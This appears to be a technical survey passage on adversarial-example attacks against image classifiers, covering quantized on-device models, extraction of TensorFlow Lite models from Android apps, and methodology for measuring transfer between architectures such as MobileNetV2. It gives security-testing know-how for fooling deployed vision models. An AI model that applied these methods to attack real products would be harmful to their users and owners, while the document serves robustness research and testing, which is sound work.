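Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function. In the ReLU6 example, 3.10 and 3.11 both become 3.106, while 3.12 becomes 3.129. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking TinyML* that the derivative is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. If an attacker backpropagated using the true derivative, almost no gradient would reach the pixels.

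Averaged over many steps, however, the staircase rises as fast as its input, so its overall slope is 1. The straight-through estimator uses this slope in place of the true derivative. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as:

y = x + stop_gradient[Quantize(x) − x]

On the forward pass, the two x terms cancel, leaving the rounded value. On the backward pass, the software treats the bracket as a constant, so the derivative is 1. If a gradient of 0.2 arrives at the activation of 3.1, multiplying it by the true derivative would give 0, but the estimator passes back 0.2. Athalye and colleagues used the same approximation against defenses with missing derivatives.

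To use the estimator, the tester has to simulate the quantized model in ordinary PyTorch or TensorFlow, with the rounding added in floating-point arithmetic. It is simpler to attack the original floating-point model and try the resulting images on the quantized copy. This is a transfer attack, but the two models are so similar that it often works nearly as well as a direct one.

### How well perturbations carry over

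In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They made copies of each network at several precisions and used an iterative attack with momentum and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the attack success rate in percent on copies with the same architecture as the surrogate.

| Surrogate | 32-bit target | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
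|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100.0 | 99.0 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8 | 92.1 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 87.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

At 8 bits, almost every perturbation still works. By comparison, Wang and colleagues used a plain iterative attack at the same budget, and their perturbations from a ResNet-50 fooled MobileNetV2 on only 33.6% of images. More perturbations fail when the model is quantized to 5 bits or fewer. Yang and colleagues discuss two possible reasons. Rounding can map the original and the altered activation to the same level, which erases the perturbation at that point, and the straight-through gradients of a low-precision model can point in a different direction from those of the original.

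They also attacked quantized copies of MobileNetV2 with perturbations from a floating-point ResNet-34. The success rate was 75.5% at 8 bits, 85.6% at 4 bits and 94.0% at 3 bits. Their own method raised the 8-bit figure to 93.2%. It fine-tunes a 2-bit surrogate for one epoch, then switches between rounded and unrounded activations during the attack. On CIFAR-10, however, lowering MobileNetV2's precision from 8 bits to 4 reduced the success rate of PGD perturbations from a ResNet-20 from 61.7% to 37.7%.

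Perturbations may transfer less well at smaller budgets. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, used quantization-aware training to make 8-bit copies of ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, then attacked the copies directly with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They used 3,000 ImageNet photographs that all the models had classified correctly. PGD fooled the 8-bit ResNet50 on 98.7% of them, but on 40.8% it fooled only the copy, so it fooled both versions on about 58%.

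The experiments differ in several ways, including the direction of transfer. Momentum is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since adding it changed Hao and colleagues' results very little. The smaller budget is a more plausible cause, but a small budget doesn't always weaken transfer. *AERIAL* (2026) reports almost perfect transfer at a budget of 0.005 for EEGNet, a network that classifies brain-wave recordings. Accuracy on its 8-bit copy was 22.57% under a direct attack and 22.78% under perturbations from the floating-point model. This is evidence about 8-bit rounding in general, but EEGNet is very different from MobileNetV2.

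### Fooling only the phone's copy

Quantization barely changes average accuracy, but it changes more individual predictions than the small difference in accuracy suggests. Hao and colleagues' MobileNet had 69.1% accuracy before quantization and 67.4% after. Exactly one of the two versions classified the image correctly in 6.3% of 30,000 cases (the original in 1,199 and the 8-bit copy in 677).

Their attack, DIVA, exploits these differences. It maximizes

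p_original(y) − c · p_quantized(y)

where each p is the probability that a model assigns to the true class y. The first term keeps the original model correct, the second makes the quantized copy wrong, and c sets the balance. In one example, the original still recognized a pineapple with 76.1% confidence, while the 8-bit copy labelled it a cairn (a pile of stones) with 79.2% confidence.

When the team had access to both models, DIVA fooled the 8-bit copy but not the original on 92.3–97% of images, compared with 30.2–50.9% for PGD. Having to keep the original correct made DIVA slightly weaker against the copy. On MobileNet, DIVA fooled the copy on 95.1% of images and PGD on 98.7%. When the team had only the quantized model, they trained a floating-point imitation of the original, and the success rate was 71.1–96.2%.

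A company that checks suspicious images only on its original model could therefore miss an attack on its phones. A tester should also run the finished images on the converted model, preferably on the phone itself. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) found that when two devices used different integer routines, their 8-bit predictions agreed on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 images, although accuracy was preserved. Floating-point predictions agreed on all 1,000.

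### Does quantization protect the model?

Much of the apparent protection from quantization, which several studies have described as a defense, comes from gradient masking. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) traces the masking to rounding activations. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from changes in the model's scores, often failed on fully quantized networks, but networks with only their weights quantized showed no apparent robustness. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) attributed the masking to vanishing gradients. After they rescaled the logits, their attacks succeeded almost every time.

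Huckelberry and colleagues' results allow a comparison at 8 bits. They queried a small quantized ResNet for CIFAR-10 with 50,000 images, trained a floating-point surrogate on its outputs, and attacked the surrogate with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how far the target's accuracy then fell, in percentage points, alongside their figures for other attacks, taken from a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto.

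| Attack | What it uses | 8-bit model | Floating-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Surrogate's gradients | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| FGSM | Surrogate's gradients | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| ZOO | Target's scores | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack, L∞ | Target's scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary Attack | Target's labels | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | Target's labels | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The 8-bit model looks robust only to attacks that rely on its scores. This is likely because its output changes in coarse steps, so a tiny change to the image often leaves the scores the same. The label-based attacks did need larger perturbations on the 8-bit model. For Boundary Attack, the L∞ distance was 0.08, compared with 0.01 on the unquantized model. The larger distances could reflect some real resistance or just a harder search, but the surrogate attacks, which used the same budget for both models, suggest little real resistance.

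Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their method exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. Their numbers don't support this well, because the method works about equally well on the floating-point model. It stands out on the 8-bit model mainly because the score-based attacks fail there.

Quantization to very low precision can make a model more vulnerable to attack. Lin and colleagues attacked a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 19.0% with 4-bit activations, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed within a point of the original 94.8%. With 3-bit rounding in the first layer, perturbations smaller than about 3/255 shrank, but larger ones grew because these pushed activations to a different quantization level. Over the same range, 8-bit levels are about 36 times finer than 3-bit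 levels, so both effects should be much weaker in an 8-bit model on a phone.

The activation function matters too. Lin and colleagues adversarially trained three versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, two of them with 2-bit activations:

| Version | Accuracy under white-box PGD | Accuracy under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 48.90% | 59.44% |

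The tanh version resisted the white-box attack better than the transferred attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. The ReLU6 version showed neither masking nor extra robustness. MobileNetV2 also uses ReLU6, so a straight-through attack on its quantized copy should work normally.

### TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile under attack

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati compared TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two libraries for running models on phones. They tested MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and InceptionV3 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs that every model had classified correctly on a PC. They ran FGSM, BIM and Boundary Attack against the floating-point models on the PC, saved the resulting images as PNG files and loaded them on an HTC U11 phone. For FGSM and BIM, ε was 0.005, or about 1.3/255 if pixel values were scaled from 0 to 1.

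Neither library was consistently more robust. With MobileNetV2 and ResNet50, TensorFlow Lite resisted FGSM and BIM better, while PyTorch Mobile resisted Boundary Attack better. With InceptionV3, the pattern reversed. The libraries also used different pretrained weights and preprocessing, so even a consistent difference would not have shown that the library caused it. Moving the same unquantized model from PC to phone usually made almost no difference. The clearest exception was Boundary Attack on PyTorch's MobileNetV2, where the success rate fell by 12.5%.

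Quantizing the models lowered the success rate in every case, by a median of 2.43% for BIM, 3.55% for FGSM and 23.77% for Boundary Attack. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati call quantization a low-cost defense, but they crafted every image on the unquantized models, so their experiment measures how well existing attacks still work after quantization. An attacker who targets the quantized model directly could do better. The large drop for Boundary Attack fits this reading because that attack, like the minimum-norm attacks, stops close to the original model's decision boundary.

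### How exposed are the models in apps?

White-box access is often realistic for a model inside an app, because the model file is on the user's phone and may itself be a public model. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), nearly half of mobile apps that use deep learning run TensorFlow Lite, and developers commonly start from pretrained models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public repository.

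*Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) compares 85 models from Android apps with those on TensorFlow Hub, and describes many app models as almost identical except for their last few layers. Fine-tuning produces this pattern when a developer keeps most of a public network and retrains the end for a new task. *Smart at what cost?* (2021) reports less overlap among the app models themselves. After removing exact duplicates, it found that 9.02% shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model, and that 4.2% differed in no more than three layers. Because they exclude duplicates, these figures understate how often apps reuse models.

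A near-copy is much less useful to an attacker than the model itself. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched 173,905 Android apps, found TensorFlow Lite code in 674 of them and extracted 244 models. TensorFlow Lite doesn't provide gradients, so they built a tool that translates a model into an equivalent PyTorch version. It worked for 226 of the 244 models (92.6%), while existing tools had worked for 16. The other 18 contained custom or outdated operations that the tool couldn't match. For most translated models, the outputs differed from those of the originals by less than 0.1% of the output range.

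They then attacked nine image classifiers from an earlier study of apps and from TensorFlow Hub. With an L2 limit of 1.0, PGD perturbations made on the translated models fooled the originals on 96.3–100% of correctly classified images. Perturbations from similar public models, which the team had fine-tuned for each task, succeeded on only 2.0–41.4%.

Zhou and colleagues emphasize an 89.03% success rate at an L2 distance of 0.01, but that figure is only for the ImageNet model, and the rate for the sign-language model at the same distance was 0.6%. If the distance is on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, it would allow a change of one 8-bit step in at most six colour values, so an ordinary image file could not store most such perturbations.

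For an app that contains its model, full access is therefore a reasonable assumption in a security test.

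## Setting up a transfer test between architectures

When an attacker can't access a target's weights, such as when the model runs on a company's server, they can craft perturbations on a surrogate model and hope they transfer to the target. To measure how often this works, a tester crafts one set of images on each of several surrogates and runs every set through several targets. The results go in a table with a row for each target and a column for each surrogate. An entry can depend more on the library that ran the attack, or on which images the tester counted, than on the choice of attack.

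### Choosing surrogates and targets

No model should be both a surrogate and a target, because attacking it would give a white-box result. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) studies whether random resizing during an attack helps transfer, and its scripts stop if a model appears in both roles. The paper warns that reusing a model this way is an easy mistake on CIFAR-10, where the defended models on RobustBench are natural choices for both.

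Average transfer rates can also include white-box results. Wang and colleagues crafted images on a ResNet-50 and averaged the success rates over 13 models and defenses, including that ResNet-50. FGSM averaged 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%. Without the ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, so FGSM's lead grows from less than three points to seven. When they crafted images on four models at once, the simplest method averaged 66.8% with those four included and 52.2% without them.

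Surrogate and target models usually share training data even when they share no weights. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that many experiments give the attacker the target's training dataset and number of classes, and that this inflates transfer scores. A test between public ImageNet models has the same limitation, so it may overestimate how well an attack would transfer to a target trained on private photographs.

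Training can also matter more than architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that perturbations can transfer poorly between two models of the same architecture if only one is adversarially trained. A tester should therefore record how each model was trained and include at least one pair with the same architecture but different weights. PyTorch's two sets of MobileNetV2 weights are convenient for this. If perturbations transfer no better between them than from MobileNetV2 to a ResNet, the difference in architecture probably isn't what limits transfer to the ResNet.

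The number of surrogate-target pairs grows quickly as models are added. Awad and colleagues had standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures, and using every model as both surrogate and target would have made 5,184 pairs. They reduced this to 128 by using four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions.

### From the surrogate to the target

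1. Resize and crop each photograph once, round it to whole pixel values, and save it as a PNG file. These are the clean images.
2. On each surrogate, attack every clean image with the same loss, ε, step size and number of steps.
3. Save the altered images as PNG files, rounded and checked against ε as in a white-box test.
4. For each target, load the clean and altered files and apply that target's own pixel scaling and normalization.
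5. For each image, record whether the target's label was right before and after the attack.

Errors in the fourth step can look like excellent transfer. If the tester prepares the files for Keras's MobileNetV2 but passes them to Keras's MobileNetV3, which uses a different pixel scale, MobileNetV3 receives nearly black images and misclassifies almost all of them. If a target needs a different input size, such as the 299 by 299 pixels of Inception v3, the tester should resize the clean and altered files in the same way. Resizing slightly blurs the perturbation, so the result reflects both the resizing and the target model.

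Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images, and Awad and colleagues used 2,000, two from each class. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

A perturbation budget of 16/255 is common, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that perturbations this large can lower accuracy just by degrading the image. They recommend 4/255 as the main test for untargeted attacks. They keep 16/255 for targeted attacks because a degraded image is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label by accident, and because most targeted attacks almost never transfer at 4/255. Testing untargeted attacks at both budgets lets a tester compare results with earlier work and see how much transfer depends on large perturbations.

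Comparing attacks at a single number of steps can favour one over another. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum reached their best transfer within about ten steps and sometimes got worse after that, as the perturbation became too specific to the surrogate. Other kinds of attack needed more steps. The researchers recommend plotting transfer success against the number of steps. The tester should choose the number of steps using a separate model, because choosing it on the final targets would use feedback that a transfer attacker doesn't have.

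The average of a row in the finished table estimates what an attacker would achieve with an arbitrary surrogate from the pool, and the maximum estimates what they would achieve with the best one. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports this kind of maximum as a worst case, treating every detector except the target as a possible surrogate.

### Three controls

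The simplest control is the target's error on the clean images. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), an extended version of Zhao and colleagues' study, shows why it matters. PGD images from a ResNet-50 had a success rate of 22.1% on one adversarially trained model, but that model had already misclassified 22.2% of the clean images, so the attack had no net effect. On another adversarially trained model, both figures were 18.6%.

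Random noise of the same size shows how much damage comes from distortion alone. For FGSM, the tester can add ε or −ε to each pixel value at random, which matches the attack in both the L∞ and the L2 norm, apart from clipping. An iterative attack leaves many pixels short of the limit, so random noise at full ε would have a larger L2 norm than the attack. Shuffling the attack's own pixel changes keeps both norms the same, but it also destroys any visible pattern. A stricter control is to add the perturbation crafted for one photograph to a different one. If that fools the target almost as often as the original pairing, the attack's success comes mostly from the perturbation's general texture rather than its fit to the particular image.

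The white-box result on the surrogate is the third control. If an attack fools its own surrogate on only half the images, poor transfer may just mean the attack is weak. Near-perfect white-box success rules out that explanation but doesn't predict good transfer.

A tester who also has the target's weights can compare transfer with a white-box attack on the target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. For example, if transferred images fool a robust model 20% of the time and a white-box attack fools it 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.5. A standard model with the same transfer rate and a white-box rate of 100% has a ratio of 0.2. Relative to the white-box attack, transfer is therefore more successful on the robust model.

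### Which images to count

The success rate can be a share of all images, of those the target classified correctly before the attack, or of those both models classified correctly. In this invented example, all three rates come from the same run:

| Images counted | Number | Mislabelled by the target after the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 45.0% |
| Target right beforehand | 800 | 260 | 32.5% |
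| Both models right beforehand | 660 | 198 | 30.0% |

The choice can even reverse a comparison. Awad and colleagues crafted images on a standard MobileNetV2 with a budget of 16/255 and tried them on two versions of ViT-B/16:

| Version of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Error after the attack | Net loss, as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.80% | 60.35% | 39.65% | 28.0% |
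| Adversarially trained | 68.15% | 57.00% | 43.00% | 16.4% |

The attack made the adversarially trained version misclassify a much smaller share of the images it had originally classified correctly. Its error over all images was higher, but it made many of those errors before the attack.

The net loss is only a lower bound on the success rate among images the target had right, because a perturbation occasionally corrects a wrong label. The standard ViT-B/16 classified 1,676 of the 2,000 images correctly before the attack and 1,207 after it, a net loss of 469. If 20 of the images it had got wrong became right, the attack must have fooled it on 489, or 29.2% of the 1,676. Only a record for each image can settle this. With such records stored as true-or-false arrays, all three rates take a few lines of Python:

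```
fooled = ~right_after
all_images = fooled.mean()
target_right = fooled[target_right_before].mean()
both_right = fooled[target_right_before & surrogate_right_before].mean()
```

A transfer rate over all images includes errors the attack didn't cause. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* avoids this by counting only images the target classified correctly before the attack, which makes detectors with different clean accuracy easier to compare. But each target then has its own set of images, and a more accurate target's set includes harder photographs, which are probably easier to push over a decision boundary.

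If the surrogate must also classify each clean image correctly, the test excludes images on which the attack started from a wrong label, but the set of images then changes with each pair of models. Zhao and colleagues used the same set for every pair by keeping only images that all four of their convolutional networks classified correctly. This selection favours easy photographs, and adding a weak model to the comparison would shrink the set for all the others. When they later added a vision transformer as a target, it misclassified 5.3% of the clean images because they had not used it in the selection.

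Jiang and Chen use all images for claims about how well an attack performs and exclude misclassified images for claims about gradients. They caution that results on the two sets differ by whole percentage points. On ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, random resizing reduced one surrogate's success rate by 16.2 points over all images and by 19.0 points over those the target classified correctly before the attack. These correctly classified images are usually the best basis for judging the harm an attack does to a target, provided the tester also reports clean accuracy.

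### Why published figures disagree

Two papers can report very different success rates for the same attack, models and budget if they use different attack libraries. Jiang and Chen ran MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to Swin-B, a transformer. The success rate was 68.6% with the torchattacks library and 42.2% with TransferAttack, which Wang and colleagues maintain. From a standard ResNet-50, the rates were 40.9% and 23.9%, respectively. The libraries have different default step sizes, numbers of steps and preprocessing, and Jiang and Chen did not measure how much each contributed.

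These gaps are larger than the differences between attacks. Within TransferAttack, ten attacks published between 2018 and 2024 scored from 30.7% to 46.1% on the adversarially trained surrogate and from 21.8% to 25.6% on the standard one. If a researcher ran a new attack in one library and compared it with an older attack's published score from the other, the change of library alone could therefore produce a large apparent improvement or decline.

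The same problem appears between papers. With a plain iterative attack at 16/255, adversarial images generated on a ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 43.6% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' extended study and 17.7% of the time in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Zhao and colleagues had removed the images Inception v3 already got wrong, which should have lowered their figure. Differences in the number of steps and the pretrained weights are plausible causes of the gap.

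Wang and colleagues recommend PyTorch's current weights, selected with `weights="DEFAULT"`, because the updated ResNets were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. For MobileNetV2, this setting selects `IMAGENET1K_V2`, the more accurate of the two sets. The tester should still record that exact name, since a later release could change the default. Wang and colleagues also advise testing saved image files, because several studies tested decimal arrays instead.

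### Comparing attacks fairly

A new attack should be compared with an older one of the same kind, under the same settings. Zhao and colleagues found that many papers instead combined the new attack with an old one and compared the combination with the old one alone. That comparison shows that the new attack adds something to the old one, but not that it is better. Only ten of the 23 attacks that Zhao's team tested had been directly compared with an earlier attack of the same kind in the original paper, although a few of the others had no predecessor.

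Settings can also be unequal. Some attacks average the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the image at each step. Zhao and colleagues compared two of them, variance tuning (VT), which adds random noise to the copies, and the older diverse inputs attack (DI), which resizes and pads them. The table gives success rates from Inception v3 to ResNet-50:

| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
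|---|---|---|
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT looks better when each attack uses its customary number of copies, but DI is almost eight points ahead when both use 20. Twenty copies require 20 times as many gradient computations, so Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. The transfer attack that Awad and colleagues used took about seven times as long as 20-step PGD, mainly because it computes gradients for 20 versions of the image at different brightness levels.

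Attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ in visibility. Zhao and colleagues found that almost every transfer attack was more noticeable than PGD at the same ε, by five measures of image quality. They also cite evidence that perturbations with larger L2 norms transfer better under the same L∞ limit. An attack may therefore transfer better partly because it uses more of the permitted change. Reporting the L2 norm and a perceptual measure would help to reveal this.

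### Uncertainty over images and over models

A success rate from a sample of images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the rate and N is the number of images counted. For a rate of 30%, the 95% interval is about ±2.8 percentage points with 1,000 images and ±1.3 with 5,000. When two attacks use the same images, the tester can often detect a smaller difference by comparing their results image by image.

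The bootstrap is a more flexible way to estimate uncertainty. The tester draws N images at random from the original N, allowing repeats, recomputes the result, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed results form the interval, which estimates how much the result would change with other photographs but the same models. To estimate how much it would change with other target models, the tester has to resample the targets instead.

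Jiang and Chen did both when they measured how random resizing changed the success rate of an adversarially trained surrogate. The figures below are in percentage points, over the images each target had right:

| What they resampled | Target | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Inception v3 | −6.13 | −8.13 to −4.21 |
| Images | ConvNeXt-B | −18.97 | −21.56 to −16.43 |
| Targets | Average of four | −12.07 | −16.94 to −7.20 |

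The intervals for Inception v3 and ConvNeXt-B are far apart, so the effect differs between these targets. This difference makes the interval for the average wide. More photographs would narrow the intervals for individual targets but would barely narrow the one for the average. Narrowing that one requires more target models. It is also only approximate, because four targets allow only 35 different resampled sets and researchers rarely choose targets at random.

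Repeating the attack with new random numbers measures only the variation caused by the attack's randomness. Over five runs on the same photographs and targets, the surrogate's average success rate with random resizing had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Adding more attacks to a comparison can also give less new evidence than it seems to. Jiang and Chen estimated that their ten attacks, which shared images and models and often used similar methods, were worth only four or five independent ones.

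## How much transfers to and from MobileNetV2

At a budget of 16/255, MobileNetV2 mislabels about a third of images perturbed by a plain iterative attack on a ResNet-50, compared with roughly 13% without any attack. Another study found an error rate of about 80% using a stronger attack and possibly different weights. Perturbations made on MobileNetV2 cause other models to misclassify between a quarter and four-fifths of the images they would otherwise get right, depending mainly on which model is attacked. These figures are all for untargeted attacks between standard models.

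### MobileNetV2 as the target

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. They took 1,000 photographs from a set compiled for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and resized them from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224. In most tests, the surrogate was a ResNet-50, the budget was 16/255, and iterative attacks took ten steps.

Their success rates are percentages of all images, and their tables don't include the clean error for comparison. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) reports clean accuracy for several of the models on the same photographs at the same size. The table combines the two sources and gives errors in percent.

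| Target | Clean error | Error after FGSM | Error after I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 7.3 | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3 (VGG-19) | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| **MobileNetV2** | 13.1 | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception v3 | 19.5 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| Swin | 4.1 | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| Visformer | – | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| PiT | – | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| ViT | 6.3 | 11.9 | 7.5 |

The first four models are convolutional. ViT, Swin and PiT are transformers, and Visformer combines both designs.

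FGSM raised MobileNetV2's error by about 35 percentage points over its clean error, and I-FGSM raised it by about 20. These are net losses of 40% and 24% of the images it had classified correctly. I-FGSM raised ViT's error by barely one point, so the reported success rate of 7.5% consists almost entirely of mistakes that ViT makes without the attack.

The baselines are approximate. Inception v3 has a lower error after I-FGSM (17.7%) than before any attack (19.5%), and an attack is very unlikely to improve a classifier, so the two studies probably used different pretrained weights for that model. They may have done so for the others too. If MobileNetV2's true clean error in the benchmark was 10% rather than 13.1%, I-FGSM added about 24 points instead of 20.

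FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM to every model in the table, although it was far weaker on the surrogate, ResNet-50. Its images fooled MobileNetV2 almost as often as they fooled ResNet-50, and fooled VGG-16 more often than either. Taking ten steps instead of one raised the error on the surrogate by 50 points but lowered it on MobileNetV2 by 15. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the iterative attack exploits details specific to the surrogate. Perturbation size probably contributes too, since ten small steps leave many pixels changed by less than the limit.

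Published figures disagree for this pair of architectures too. Wang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM, the iterative attack with momentum, on a ResNet-50 and measured an error of 53.4% on MobileNetV2 with the resulting images. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* reports 79.8% for the same attack, source architecture and photographs. This gap of 26 points is larger than the one between FGSM and I-FGSM, and different weights or attack settings could explain it.

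### MobileNetV2 as the surrogate

Awad and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer from MobileNetV2 and three other small surrogates: DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer ViT-Tiny/16. Most of the eight targets were much larger. The results here are for the standard versions of all these models, with 2,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

Their attack was momentum integrated gradients, which transfers much better than I-FGSM. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it raised MobileNetV2's error to 63.7%, compared with 33.6% for I-FGSM. The figures below are therefore higher than a plain attack would produce.

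The table gives each target's top-1 accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then on adversarial images made with each surrogate. Lower accuracy on the adversarial images means better transfer. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on MobileNetV2's adversarial images, as a share of clean accuracy.

| Target | Clean | From DenseNet121 | From EfficientNet-B0 | From MobileNetV2 | From ViT-Tiny/16 | Share lost to MobileNetV2 |
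|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 73.05 | 18.60 | 5.35 | 21.30 | 26.25 | 71% |
| DenseNet201 | 74.80 | 8.45 | 15.05 | 27.00 | 34.25 | 64% |
| ResNet152 | 72.80 | 17.30 | 16.35 | 28.85 | 34.60 | 60% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.20 | 26.00 | 14.35 | 37.70 | 41.80 | 51% |
| NASNetLarge | 80.60 | 27.15 | 24.20 | 40.85 | 47.85 | 49% |
| ResNetRS152 | 80.60 | 30.65 | 23.75 | 43.80 | 43.55 | 46% |
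| EfficientNetV2-L | 84.35 | 46.85 | 39.45 | 60.35 | 59.40 | 28% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.80 | 53.05 | 43.85 | 60.35 | 33.90 | 28% |
| Average | 78.28 | 28.51 | 22.79 | 40.03 | 40.20 | 49% |

An attacker with only MobileNetV2 could halve the accuracy of a typical target in this group. EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet121 were better surrogates against all eight targets. Their average leads over MobileNetV2 were 17 and 12 points respectively, too large to be due to chance. The smallest lead, DenseNet121's 2.7 points against MobileNetV3-Large, could be due to chance with 2,000 images. ViT-Tiny matched MobileNetV2 on average, but only because it did so well against the other transformer.

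MobileNetV2 looks better beside older and larger surrogates. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* includes results for MI-FGSM from six surrogates. Five of its targets were never surrogates in that comparison: three transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which process patches of the image with ordinary fully connected layers. Average accuracy on those five was 88.2% before the attack. The table gives it after the attack:

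| Surrogate | Average accuracy of the five targets |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 51.5% |
| **MobileNetV2** | 59.1% |
| Swin-B | 59.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.9% |
| VGG-19 | 63.8% |
| Inception v3 | 66.5% |

In Awad and colleagues' experiment, MobileNetV2 was about as good a surrogate as ResNet-50, which has seven times as many parameters, and a better one than VGG-19, which has about 40 times as many. Its small size therefore doesn't seem to be why it didn't do better. The best surrogate, EfficientNet-B0, is also small, with 5.3 million parameters.

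### Models from the same family

Perturbations often transfer best between versions of one architecture. Awad and colleagues cite the pairs DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. In each case, the surrogate from the target's family lowered the target's accuracy more than any of the other three surrogates did.

A low accuracy can also mean that the target is easy to fool or that the surrogate is good against everything. A simple calculation separates these effects from the match between the two models. Add the target's average accuracy over the four surrogates to the surrogate's average over the eight targets, then subtract the overall average of 32.88%. The result is the accuracy to expect if the particular pairing made no difference. Applied to Awad and colleagues' figures, it gives:

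| Surrogate and target | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny/16 to ViT-B/16 | 55.1% | 33.9% | −21.2 |
| DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 | 16.8% | 8.5% | −8.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 19.9% | 14.4% | −5.5 |
| MobileNetV2 to MobileNetV3-Large | 25.0% | 21.3% | −3.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 to MobileNetV3-Large | 7.8% | 5.4% | −2.4 |
| MobileNetV2 to EfficientNet-B7 | 37.1% | 37.7% | +0.6 |

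Attacks transfer much better within a family for the transformers, and modestly better for the convolutional networks. Some of the smaller differences may understate this advantage, because accuracy can't fall below zero and several of the accuracies are already close to it.

Adversarial examples generated on MobileNetV2 fooled MobileNetV3-Large more often than any other target, but mostly because MobileNetV3-Large was weak in general. They cut its accuracy to 21.30%, compared with 18.60% for examples from DenseNet121 and 5.35% for examples from EfficientNet-B0. Awad and colleagues attribute the EfficientNet-B0 result to design elements that EfficientNet shares with MobileNetV3.

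Shared components don't always help transfer, though. EfficientNet consists mainly of the inverted residual blocks that Sandler and colleagues introduced in MobileNetV2, yet perturbations from MobileNetV2 did no better than expected on EfficientNet-B7. They did more damage to DenseNet201 and ResNet152, which have different blocks. Another MobileNet may therefore not be the best surrogate for attacking a phone app that probably runs a MobileNet.

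### Convolutional networks and transformers

A change from convolutional networks to transformers usually reduces transfer. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, the three convolutional surrogates cost ViT-B/16 between 28% and 48% of its clean accuracy, while ViT-Tiny cost it 60%. With MI-FGSM, *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* reports the following results for perturbations made on MobileNetV2:

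| Target | Type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 88.7% | 18.7% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 92.7% | 26.4% | 72% |
| Inception v3 | Convolutional | 80.5% | 31.0% | 61% |
| Mixer-B/16 | MLP-Mixer | 82.5% | 46.9% | 43% |
| Mixer-L/16 | MLP-Mixer | 76.5% | 44.4% | 42% |
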